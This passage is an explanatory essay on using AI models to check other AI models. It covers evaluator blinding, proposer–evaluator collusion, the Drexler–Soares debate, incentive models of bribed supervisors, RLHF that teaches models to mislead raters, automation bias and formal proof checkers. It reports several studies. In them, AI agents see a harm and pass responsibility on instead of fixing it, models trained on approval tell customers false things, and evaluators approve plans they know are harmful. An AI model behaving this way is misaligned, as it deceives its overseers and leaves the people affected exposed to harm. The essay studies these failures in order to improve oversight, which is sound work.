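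AI evaluators have an advantage over fingerprint examiners, who cannot forget what they have read. The supplier can give the plan alone to one fresh copy of the model and the plan with its rationale to another, then have an ordinary program compare the verdicts. The second copy also has no earlier verdict to defend. Because one model's verdicts vary by chance, each version of the input needs several runs, as in Brown and colleagues' experiment.

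The supplier can use the comparison to decide which plans should get its most expensive checks. For example, the invented evaluator from earlier, which approves plans more readily when it sees a rationale, might review 1,000 plans, of which 100 are defective. Without the rationales, it rejects 69 defective plans and about 143 sound ones. With them, it rejects 50 defective plans and about 60 sound ones. If every change is from rejection to approval, about 100 plans change verdict, and 19 of those are defective. The supplier can catch all 19 by checking only the plans that changed verdict against the clinics' diaries.

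The first stage is blind only if the plan does not contain the rationale. A step named "convert the dates from US format" reveals the proposer's reasoning, and so does a code comment explaining why deleting the database is safe. Cai and colleagues found that explanations inflated the ratings of wrong answers more when the answer and explanation formed one continuous text. The supplier can ask the proposer to write the two separately, or have a program strip the comments before the first stage. Human reviewers of formal proofs can take a similar precaution by working out what a formal statement means before they read its intended meaning.

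### Errors that blinding leaves in place

Withholding the rationale keeps it from influencing the evaluator but doesn't prevent errors the evaluator would make anyway. Even without reading a rationale, the supplier's same-model evaluator misses 82% of the defective plans at day-first clinics, because it learned to read 03/04 the same way as the proposer.

Cai and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much each problem can matter. In the main test, the evaluators accepted 58% of wrong answers without explanations and about 70% with them. On a set of easier questions, which the evaluators answered correctly 93.2% of the time on their own, they accepted 16% of deliberately wrong answers without explanations and 23% with persuasive ones. The two sets differ in how the wrong answers came about as well as in difficulty. Still, blinding prevented a modest share of the misses in both sets,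 and the evaluators missed far more where they did not know the answers themselves.

The Mayfield error also had a cause that blinding would not have removed. The inspector general found that the two men's prints were unusually similar, which was why the database search had picked out Mayfield's. A second examiner who did not know the first verdict would still have had to compare two prints that were hard to tell apart.

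Blinding also doesn't supply information that both the proposer and the evaluator lack, such as the table of home visits missing from the inventory. To find that table, the evaluator needs another source, such as the old database.

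## Shared goals and shared responsibility between the two roles

Withholding the rationale does not help if the evaluator recognizes a defect and approves the plan anyway. Suppose a migration plan deletes the clinic's old database, although the last backup is a year old. One evaluator might approve the plan because it has no information about the backup's age, while another might note the age in its log and still approve the plan. The clinic loses the same records either way, but better information would help only the first evaluator.

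An evaluator may also never look for a defect it could find. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) similarly distinguishes human supervisors who misreport what their monitoring found from those who accept payment to stop monitoring. The supplier can't tell from the verdict alone whether an evaluator never checked the backup or checked it and said nothing. It has to read the log to see which files the evaluator opened and what it wrote about them.

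### Two copies with one goal

Two components with the same goal can favor the same bad plans without exchanging anything except the plan. Let V be the value that both components assign to an outcome. The proposer offers a plan only if it prefers the plan to doing nothing:

V(plan) > V(no migration)

An evaluator that applies the same V to the same information as the proposer gets the same answer, so it accepts every plan the proposer offers.

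For example, training might lead both components to value a migration finished by Monday at 10 points, minus one point for each lost appointment that the clinic is likely to notice. A plan that deletes the old database on Sunday meets the deadline but loses 30 appointments, of which the clinic will probably notice three. Both components give this plan 7 points and a delay 0 points. Even if the evaluator correctly predicts that all 30 appointments will be lost, it approves the plan because its goal gives no weight to the other 27.

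When the proposer and evaluator are copies with the same goal, the pipeline is best described as one agent that writes a plan and then rereads it, since merging the two components would not change what it does. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) similarly describes a supervisor and a worker who collude as behaving "as if they are a single player". Unlike the copies, however, the two people first have to agree on how to share the gains.

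An evaluator with the same goal as the proposer can still catch some mistakes. If the proposer omits a table and the migration would crash as a result, fixing the plan serves the goal they share. But the evaluator will not stop a plan that serves that goal at the clinic's expense.

The single-agent description is exact only if the proposer and evaluator have the same goals, and it is uncertain how far a language model has a stable goal that persists across prompts. Rajasekaran made a separate evaluator more skeptical by rewriting its prompt, so instructions can make two copies of a model behave differently. Self-attribution bias can produce leniency similar to that from a shared goal, but starting a new conversation removes much of it, whereas a goal that training has built into the parameters would remain.

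### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Drexler disputes a common objection to using some AI systems to check others, which is that very capable systems will inevitably collude against the people they work for. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints his 2019 argument, which concerns systems that answer questions at a superhuman level, including questions about what to do. He assumes that any of them might be deceptive. He needs to show only that designers can arrange such systems so that collusion is a losing strategy, not that the systems never collude.

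He lists six conditions that make collusion harder and argues that ordinary good design tends to supply each of them.

| Condition that disrupts collusion | Design choice that supplies it |
|---|---|
| Many systems would have to take part | Several systems propose competing answers |
| A single defector can spoil it | Several critics examine each answer, and any one of them can expose a fault |
| The systems have different histories and objectives | Proposers and critics compete, for instance because critics earn rewards for finding faults |
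| Information flows through few channels | Each system communicates only with those it needs |
| Each decision stands alone | Fixed models answer each question without a memory of earlier ones |
| The systems do not all know the same facts about their situation | Training gives each system the information for its own task |

Designers have reasons besides preventing collusion to want most of these features. For example, competing proposals improve quality, and limiting channels avoids unwanted dependencies. If Drexler is right, then, protection against collusion takes little extra work. In a later comment, Drexler adds that defectors make large conspiracies difficult even among people, and that among AI systems "intentional diversity can almost guarantee failures of AI-to-AI alignment".

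The argument is much stronger for a large, varied group of systems than for the clinic's pipeline. The pipeline has one proposer and one evaluator, so only two components would have to collude, and there is no third that could refuse to go along. A bad plan goes through if the evaluator doesn't object.

### Soares's objection and the replies

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares objects to Drexler's broader proposal to replace one general AI system with many specialized services. He thinks that either the parts will lack whatever makes general intelligence powerful and be too weak to matter, or one part will contain enough general intelligence to have "a whole alignment problem" of its own. The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Soares addressed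 his objection to an imaginary Drexler and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the proposals he discussed.

The objection is weak for a database migration, which divides easily into steps. It is stronger for a task like inventing a new technology, where one component may need a broad understanding of the whole problem to propose anything useful.

Drexler replies that Soares has confused the services proposal with the argument about collusion, which does not require limiting the intelligence of the components. This answers the worry about lost capability. The alignment problem remains for the capable component, but Drexler already assumes that the components cannot be trusted and relies on them to contain one another.

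The disagreement is then about whether the other components can recognize a harmful plan from the most capable one, and whether they will object if they do. Breaking up collusion only makes them more willing to object. If a proposer understands databases far better than an honest evaluator does, the evaluator may approve a harmful plan because it doesn't understand the plan.

Critics also argue that if many very capable systems would all gain from cooperating, they will find ways to do so, including ones their designers have not thought of. Drexler answers that dismissing a promising approach on these grounds "calls for something like a theorem". This is a fair reply to the claim that collusion is inevitable. But he has no theorem either, and a designer choosing a safety system needs to know how likely collusion is in that system, not just that collusion can sometimes fail.

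Soares raises the separate concern that undivided systems built by someone else will become dangerous before the divided ones can do enough good. Drexler thinks people could use systems with limited tasks to build strong defenses first. This dispute about the pace of AI development matters a great deal for Drexler's overall strategy, but it does not affect whether a given evaluator will reject a given plan.

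### Which premises current models bear out

Current language models fit some of Drexler's conditions well. Since a model keeps no record of earlier conversations by default, a designer can make each review a separate decision. The designer can also control what passes between the components. Both advantages shrink when agents work for hours, keep notes or share a folder of files.

Different histories are much harder to find. A proposer and an evaluator made from one base model have almost the same history, and even models from different companies share training text and many mistakes. These shared mistakes are a reason to doubt that using models from different companies provides the diversity the argument needs, although they do not prove that the models share goals. Language models can readily play diverse roles, as Drexler has since argued, but assigning different roles does not give the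 proposer and evaluator different histories.

The condition about limited knowledge also fits today's general-purpose models poorly. Drexler expected developers to train systems on information relevant to their tasks, often leaving out general knowledge of the world. These models instead learn from text on almost every subject, including how AI systems work and how people evaluate them. A designer can still withhold the facts of a particular case, such as which other components will review a plan.

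Drexler's remaining conditions are mostly up to the designer, who can add critics to any pipeline, give each one a veto, and reward them for finding faults. Whether those rewards are large enough depends on what the evaluator gains by staying silent.

### When a supervisor gains from silence

Economists have studied this problem in firms, where different objectives alone do not prevent collusion. In Jean Tirole's 1986 model, a supervisor and a worker each care about their own income, yet they may cooperate against the owner because both can gain.

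In the model Mookherjee describes, the worker knows whether conditions are good or bad, but the owner does not. When conditions are good, the worker could pretend they were bad and put in less effort, so the owner must pay extra to prevent this. A supervisor sometimes finds proof that conditions are good, which would let the owner avoid the extra payment. The supervisor can hide this proof but cannot invent it. A supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by hiding it, so the worker can offer a share of the extra payment in return for silence.

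Suppose the clinic hires a contractor to plan its migration and a reviewer to check the plan. The reviewer finds proof of a defect that would cost the contractor $1,000 to fix, and the contractor offers the reviewer $600 to say nothing. The table shows each person's gain or loss, excluding their usual pay.

| Clinic's reward for a proven defect | If the reviewer reports it | If the reviewer accepts $600 |
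|---|---|---|
| None | Reviewer $0, contractor −$1,000 | Reviewer $600, contractor −$600 |
| $1,200 | Reviewer $1,200, contractor −$1,000 | Reviewer $600, contractor −$600 |

Without a reward for reporting, both people gain from silence. With a reward of $1,200, the contractor cannot make a worthwhile offer, because silence saves them only $1,000. In general, reporting is more profitable if the reward exceeds the most the other side would pay for silence. The clinic can also lower that amount, for instance by paying for half of any repairs.

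*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting supervision among several self-interested regulators can make collusion easier to prevent. The result applies when regulators make only offers that the firm will accept whatever its circumstances. Suppose that fixing the defect costs the contractor $1,000 when its engineers are busy and $400 when they are idle. A reviewer who also audits the contractor's staffing knows when to ask for $1,000 to stay quiet. If the clinic gives the staffing audit to someone else, the plan reviewer can be sure of acceptance only by asking for $400 or less. The clinic can then make reporting the better choice by offering the reviewer a reward just above $400. The restriction on offers matters because a reviewer willing to risk refusal could ask for nearly $1,000 and report the defect if the contractor refused.

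The clinic could instead have two reviewers examine the same plan. If both find the proof and either can claim the reward, the contractor has to pay each of them at least as much as the reward. A reward of $501 would push the total above $1,000. Mookherjee describes related models in which outside auditors cross-check internal ones, or supervisors with overlapping duties check one another's reports.

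Preventing collusion sometimes costs the owner nothing. In Tirole's model, this is true if the supervisor is indifferent to risk. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, found that in a model where the supervisor monitors effort, the possibility of collusion adds no cost if the supervisor's report is hard information, which is evidence that the supervisor can conceal but not fabricate, as Tirole also assumed.

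A badly chosen training reward can give an AI evaluator the same incentives as a bribe. Suppose the supplier gives the proposer and the evaluator 10 points each whenever a migration finishes on time. The evaluator then loses 10 points by rejecting a defective plan, just as the reviewer gives up $600 by reporting one. Giving the evaluator more than 10 points for each proven defect would make rejection the better choice.

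Rewarding every reported defect would encourage false alarms like those in Song's experiment, so the supplier has to be strict about proof. It could reward only findings that an ordinary program can reproduce, such as an appointment that is in the old database but missing after a trial conversion.

Adding a second copy of the evaluator also differs from hiring a second reviewer. The contractor has to pay each reviewer separately because their incomes are separate. If two copies of the evaluator share one reward for on-time migrations, both lose by rejecting the plan, so neither has a reason to dissent.

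### When nobody takes responsibility

Evaluators can also stay silent about a defect when they have nothing to gain from silence, because each treats the defect as another component's job. This diffusion of responsibility can occur even when the proposer and evaluator do not share a goal.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams made from the same model, using five Claude models. In a team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program's safety score was the share of sepsis cases it caught. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of them while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because even the cheapest way to catch 95% of cases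 among the test patients would have cost $1,445 per patient.

Teams built from Claude Mythos Preview scored 59 percentage points lower on average than the same model working alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. The models' individual values do not explain the large gaps, since the team members were copies of the model that did better alone.

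The second task was to build a program that recommends news articles, with a limit on misinformation and a target for total views. Mythos Preview's gap on this task was three points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17 points. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave in a team on another task.

Some teams had a reviewer who had to approve each programmer's work, and these teams most closely match a proposer and an evaluator. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and reviews by the manager, each with ordinary instructions and with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap under either set of instructions.

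Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better on the sepsis task. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change anyone's files. Some teams also had a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements. The table gives the gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, averaged across the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News program |
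|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

A lead alone barely improved the news program, and even the combination did worse than a single agent there. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, teams of Opus 4.1 agents also scored worse on ethics than a single agent. Adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command raised their scores above the single agent's.

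To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, seen a harmful result and tried to fix it. It also recorded whether agents who saw the harm passed responsibility to someone else or argued that no fix was needed. Mythos Preview teams tested the complete sepsis program less often than the single agent, found harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they found.

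These behaviors account statistically for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task. Adjusting for whether anyone tested the program and found harm reduces the advantage from 24.1 points to 16.8. Also adjusting for whether anyone tried to fix the harm reduces it to 3.9. Much of the difference therefore seems to arise after an agent has seen the problem. The split between finding and fixing is rough, because an agent can only fix a harm that it has found.

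On the news program, the same behaviors account for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that share is not statistically significant. The sepsis figure does not prove causation either, because Srinivasan and colleagues randomly assigned the team structures but not the testing or fixing. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support each positive finding with a quotation. The stronger evidence is that giving one agent responsibility and authority changed the sepsis results.

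The safety document barely changed how often agents tested the sepsis program, and these behaviors account for only 6% of its benefit. Srinivasan and colleagues think it instead made the programmers more cautious in their own parts of the work. That would explain why the document and the lead worked best together.

Adding a second evaluator can reduce the share of plans that get checked if each evaluator relies on the other. Suppose a lone evaluator runs a trial conversion for 90% of the supplier's plans, leaving 10% untested. If two evaluators each test a random 60% of plans, 16% go untested (0.4 × 0.4). The second evaluator improves coverage only if both still test more than about 68% of plans.

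The supplier could make one evaluator responsible for confirming that every appointment reaches the new database on the right date, and give it authority to stop the migration whichever step is at fault. This should reduce the risk that everyone leaves the trial conversion to someone else. It also makes that evaluator's blind spots matter more, because if it misreads 03/04 as 4 March, the other components may assume that someone has already checked the dates.

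## What human evaluators add

A receptionist at the clinic could catch the date error without understanding databases. She knows the clinic closes on Sundays, can compare converted records with the printed diary or phone a patient, and will be at the desk on Monday if appointments are missing. Her experience, information and stake in the result differ from those of two language models that learned from the same text and read the same inventory. People's mistakes also seem to overlap less than models' do. Kohli estimates that ten people provide about twice as many effective votes as nine models.

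These advantages can shrink. Models pick up some of their mistakes from human writing, training on human approval can teach a proposer what reviewers overlook, and reviewers who see an AI system's advice may adopt it.

### What users notice

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether user feedback helps models fix problems they would otherwise leave in place. In one test, they had Gemini 3 Flash insert four kinds of error into a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests. One kind removed an essential detail, such as changing a database command to delete every account instead of only inactive users' accounts. Another test used 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

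A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with the feedback and once without it. When only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions and could choose either one or declare a tie.

| Model revising the answer | Problems fixed without feedback | Problems fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
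| Qwen3-8B, inserted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

With feedback, more of the changes corrected factual errors, filled gaps or fixed logic, and fewer were changes of style, which the judge tended to favor.

The judge had most trouble with errors that a model close to its own ability could not fix alone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this connection directly by having Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen3-8B's revisions, only one of which had removed the inserted error. Gemini chose the right revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, but 72.2% when it had needed feedback. A model is therefore worse at judging whether an error has been fixed when it cannot fix that error itself, though it still does better than chance.

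In the first test, the model that inserted each error also wrote the feedback, so the result shows the value of knowing what is wrong, not of human judgment in particular. The real complaints came from people, but those results are less certain. A model decided whether each revision had addressed the complaint, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Users can also complain about things that were right.

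In a smaller test, even vague feedback helped. Telling Qwen3-8B only that its answer contained a problem raised the share of errors it fixed from 49.2% to 59.5%. So a receptionist who can say only that Monday's appointments look odd may still give the supplier information its models lack.

### Mistakes that models learn from people

People wrote most of the training text, so a human reviewer may share its misconceptions. A reviewer in the supplier's American office might read 03/04 as 4 March for the same reason the model does, and so would catch few of the misread dates from clinics that write the day first. A useful reviewer is someone whose experience differs from what most of the training text reflects, such as the receptionist who writes the dates.

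But people and models do not share all their weaknesses. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people and three language models rated the logic of comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. People were relatively lenient toward hasty generalizations and false dilemmas, while the models were strict about false dilemmas and more lenient toward appeals to nature and tradition. This is a reason to combine human and model evaluators, although average ratings for each kind of fallacy do not show how often a person and a model miss the same fallacy.

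### When approval becomes the training signal

A human reviewer and an AI proposer can become dependent even though they share no parameters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training, developers train a second model to predict people's ratings and use its predictions as the reward. An answer that only looks right can receive the same reward as one that is right. Over time, the proposer's remaining errors may be the ones that raters fail to notice.

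*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks. In one, 35 people read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. Each task had 250 questions, and the evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

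| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers became barely more accurate. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since the students who evaluated programs spent slightly longer on those written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before). Those programs were harder to read, and some of the wrong ones passed every test the students wrote.

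Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the training code. In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted the ratings never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on general chatbot preferences with full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose.

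The reanalysis weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has effects as large as those Wen and colleagues measured. It does not overturn the human results, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study or rerun the other two versions. They also agree that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

Both results suggest that training on approval does the most harm when the rater cannot check the answer. A manager who approves migration plans without access to the old database is in much the same position as the raters in the reading experiment, where the passage was cut off by mistake. If the supplier trains its proposer on that manager's approvals, the proposer can get more approvals by sounding confident about the backup than by checking it.

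*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a small model, Llama-3-8B, before and after training for customer satisfaction. The model acted as an assistant in a simulated shop where customers could see only the prices and had to ask it about everything else. When it had no information about whether the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted, the share of replies claiming the product had that feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% after training. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's own probability estimates did not worsen to the same degree, so the training mainly changed what it told customers.

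Evidence from models that companies have released is more mixed. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared open models before and after the training that follows pretraining. Across 15 models, asking for sources raised the rate of invented citations by 41.5 percentage points more after this training than before it. A simple scoring model based only on surface features of citations scored the further-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mostly because it contained more citations. But Naboulsi's verdict on whether reward hacking is the cause is "possibly, but not proven", since a model that merely follows the instruction to give sources could behave the same way.

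If approval training does have this effect, a manager who reads the plans as carefully as before will still miss a larger share of the defects, because more of them will be the kind she does not notice.

### Advice before judgment

A reviewer often sees an AI system's recommendation along with the case. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such recommendations too readily. It includes following wrong advice and overlooking problems the system did not flag.

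A randomized trial in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how wrong advice affected diagnosis among 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 14.0 percentage points lower than the others (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) after statistical adjustment. The drop was probably larger on the three cases with errors, because the other three recommendations were unaltered. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

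Experience only partly protects human evaluators from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

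*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect when 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The advice improved accuracy overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct first judgment at a rate of about 7%. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier one, and its influence grew under time pressure. The final answer therefore combines two opinions and can no longer serve as a separate check on the AI's estimate. Giving the advice that much weight is not a mistake in itself, since it is sensible to average two independent and equally good estimates.

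*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they had a favorable attitude toward AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI advice can also make reviewers less willing to pass a difficult case to someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate.

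People do not always defer to AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in a fact-checking experiment that people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so the same reviewer can undervalue good advice and still check less carefully after receiving it. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, the notes of doctors who received AI-written assessments could not be reliably distinguished from other doctors' notes. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but the trial did not test whether they would catch deliberately planted errors.

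### Committing to a judgment first

Research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces overreliance. It does not necessarily make their final decisions more accurate. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see a GPT-4 system's opinion either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw it first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On final diagnoses and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

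This is less surprising given that the AI system scored at least 87% alone, while doctors without AI scored 75%. When the advice is usually better than the reviewer's own judgment, deferring to it raises the average score. The evaluator of a migration plan, however, is needed for the cases where the proposer is wrong, and Everett and colleagues did not test deliberately wrong advice. The doctors who committed first still benefited from the AI's opinion. After they saw it, their scores on diagnoses and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

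The person can also influence the AI. Doctors in the group that answered first pasted their answers into the prompt along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyze the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not keep its analysis separate from them. Instructing an AI to be independent is a weak safeguard when the other opinion is already in its prompt.

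The supplier could instead have the receptionist and the AI evaluator review a plan without seeing each other's verdicts, and call in a second person when they disagree. Mistakes they both make would still get through.

### Who seems to have written the plan

Nahar and colleagues' experiment on fallacies mainly tested the effect of authorship labels. They told some participants that a person had written the comments, others that an AI had, and others that the comments came from one of two kinds of collaboration. They told a final group nothing about who wrote them. All participants rated comments from the same pool on a scale from 1 to 5.

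| Label | Average logic rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Comments without a fallacy averaged 3.84, with little difference between labels. People who believed a human was the main author therefore rated sound comments only about half a point above flawed ones, compared with about 1.4 points when there was no label. Participants also spent about three minutes less on the task when the label named a human as the main author, but they were just as confident in their ratings.

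GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave much the same ratings whatever the label, but that does not make them better judges of arguments. Gemini had the largest gap between its ratings of sound and flawed comments, about 1.2 points, which is slightly smaller than the gap for people who saw no label. In this test, hiding the author from human evaluators helped more than replacing them with a model would have.

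The experiment used short comments and American participants recruited online, so engineers reviewing a technical plan may respond differently. Still, a supplier can hide the label with almost no effort. A plan presented as "written by our engineers with AI assistance" might get a gentler review than the same plan with no author listed.

### Plans that exceed what a reviewer can check

Even a careful, unbiased person has limited time and knowledge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked people to compare the revised answers directly, but the annotators found it too difficult because the answers were long and covered many subjects. A reviewer who is less capable than the proposer can also do harm. Fuqua (2026), in *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck*, describes a Yale trial with more than 500 professionals in which reviewers often edited a strong model's work toward average.

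One response is to give the reviewer an AI critic that lists possible defects in the plan. Another is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each debater gains by exposing flaws in the other's case, so the person may only have to judge the points in dispute. Wen and colleagues cite encouraging work on both from 2024. Nat McAleese and colleagues reported that model critics help catch bugs in model-written code, and Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that debates between more persuasive models lead to more truthful answers. However, Wen and colleagues noted that most such studies had not tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors.

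The judge also needs information to check the arguments against. According to Chandna and colleagues, the judges in Khan's study could not read the whole story but had several other sources of information about whether an argument was correct. Without such information, a judge can only reward whichever side sounds better. The usefulness of an AI's explanations also depends on whether people can check its output. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase overreliance, but that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

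Critics and debaters can also adopt the proposer's framing. If both debaters share the proposer's base model, they may argue at length about the backup while both read 03/04 as 4 March. The manager hears a serious dispute and may reasonably assume it covered everything important.

A critic can make some defects easier to find and others harder. Suppose a plan has 40 steps, one of which is defective, and the manager has time to check ten. If she chooses at random, she has a 25% chance of checking the defective step. Now suppose a critic lists ten suspicious steps and, when it can recognize the defect, includes the defective step 80% of the time. Checking the listed steps then raises her chance from 25% to 80%. But if the defect comes from a mistake that the critic shares with the proposer, the step may never appear on the list, and her chance then falls to zero.

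She could reserve some of her ten checks for steps that are not on the list, but a check on a listed step has a better chance of finding a defect that the critic can recognize. With these numbers, checking unlisted steps is worthwhile only if more than about two thirds of the defects are ones the critic cannot recognize.

People can often avoid this problem by checking the result instead of the steps. If the clinic's appointments are spread evenly over the year, reading the month first moves about 36% of them to the wrong date. The rest stay correct because the day is above 12 or is the same number as the month. If a receptionist compares ten random appointments from a trial conversion with the printed diary, she will find at least one wrong date about 99% of the time, however many steps the plan has. She does not need to understand the conversion or trust anyone's account of it. But the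 comparison covers only what the diary records, so it would not reveal that the plan's last step deletes the insurer's records of cancelled appointments.

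## What formal checkers guarantee

A formal checker can prove that a claim holds for every possible record, whereas the receptionist checks only the ten converted records she compares with the diary. The proof doesn't require anyone to trust the model that wrote the conversion. But it covers only the exact claim that someone wrote down, and the same model may have written that claim.

### From a statement to a verdict

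Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked completely, down to the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. Lean, the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, is also a programming language, so people can use it to prove facts about programs.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The process has four steps:

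1. The author writes the statement in Lean's formal language: if a = 2j and b = 2k for some whole numbers j and k, then a + b = 2m for some whole number m.
2. The author supplies a proof, which here means naming m (it is j + k) and showing that 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). Authors usually write short commands and let search programs fill in the details.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that checks each step against fixed rules.
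4. The kernel accepts the proof if every step is valid and the steps establish the statement. If the author had named j × k instead, the calculation would fail and the kernel would reject the proof.

Only the kernel, the part of the checker that verifies proofs, has to be correct. Lecture notes from MIT classify everything else, including code written by language models, as "untrusted search". A mistake in the search programs can waste time but cannot make a sound kernel accept an invalid proof.

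The kernel ignores comments and has no information about the author, so its verdict does not depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it is. Plausible explanations made most of Cai and colleagues' evaluators more lenient, but they cannot affect the kernel. Shared training does not matter either, because the kernel is not trained. If the kernel has no faults, it accepts no invalid proofs, whichever model wrote them. In this respect it is more like the simple backup at Sizewell B than a panel of models.

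A rejection is less informative than an acceptance. The kernel rejects unfinished proofs of true statements as well as attempted proofs of false ones, so a rejected migration plan may still be safe.

Formal proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days.

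### Tests and simulators

Unit tests give a weaker form of the same protection. A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected answer. Persuasion can't change the result, but the test covers only the inputs that someone chose. If the only test date for the clinic is 25/04, a lenient conversion program will pass the test and still misread 03/04.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives an example of the difference in *Lean* (2026). He reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input.

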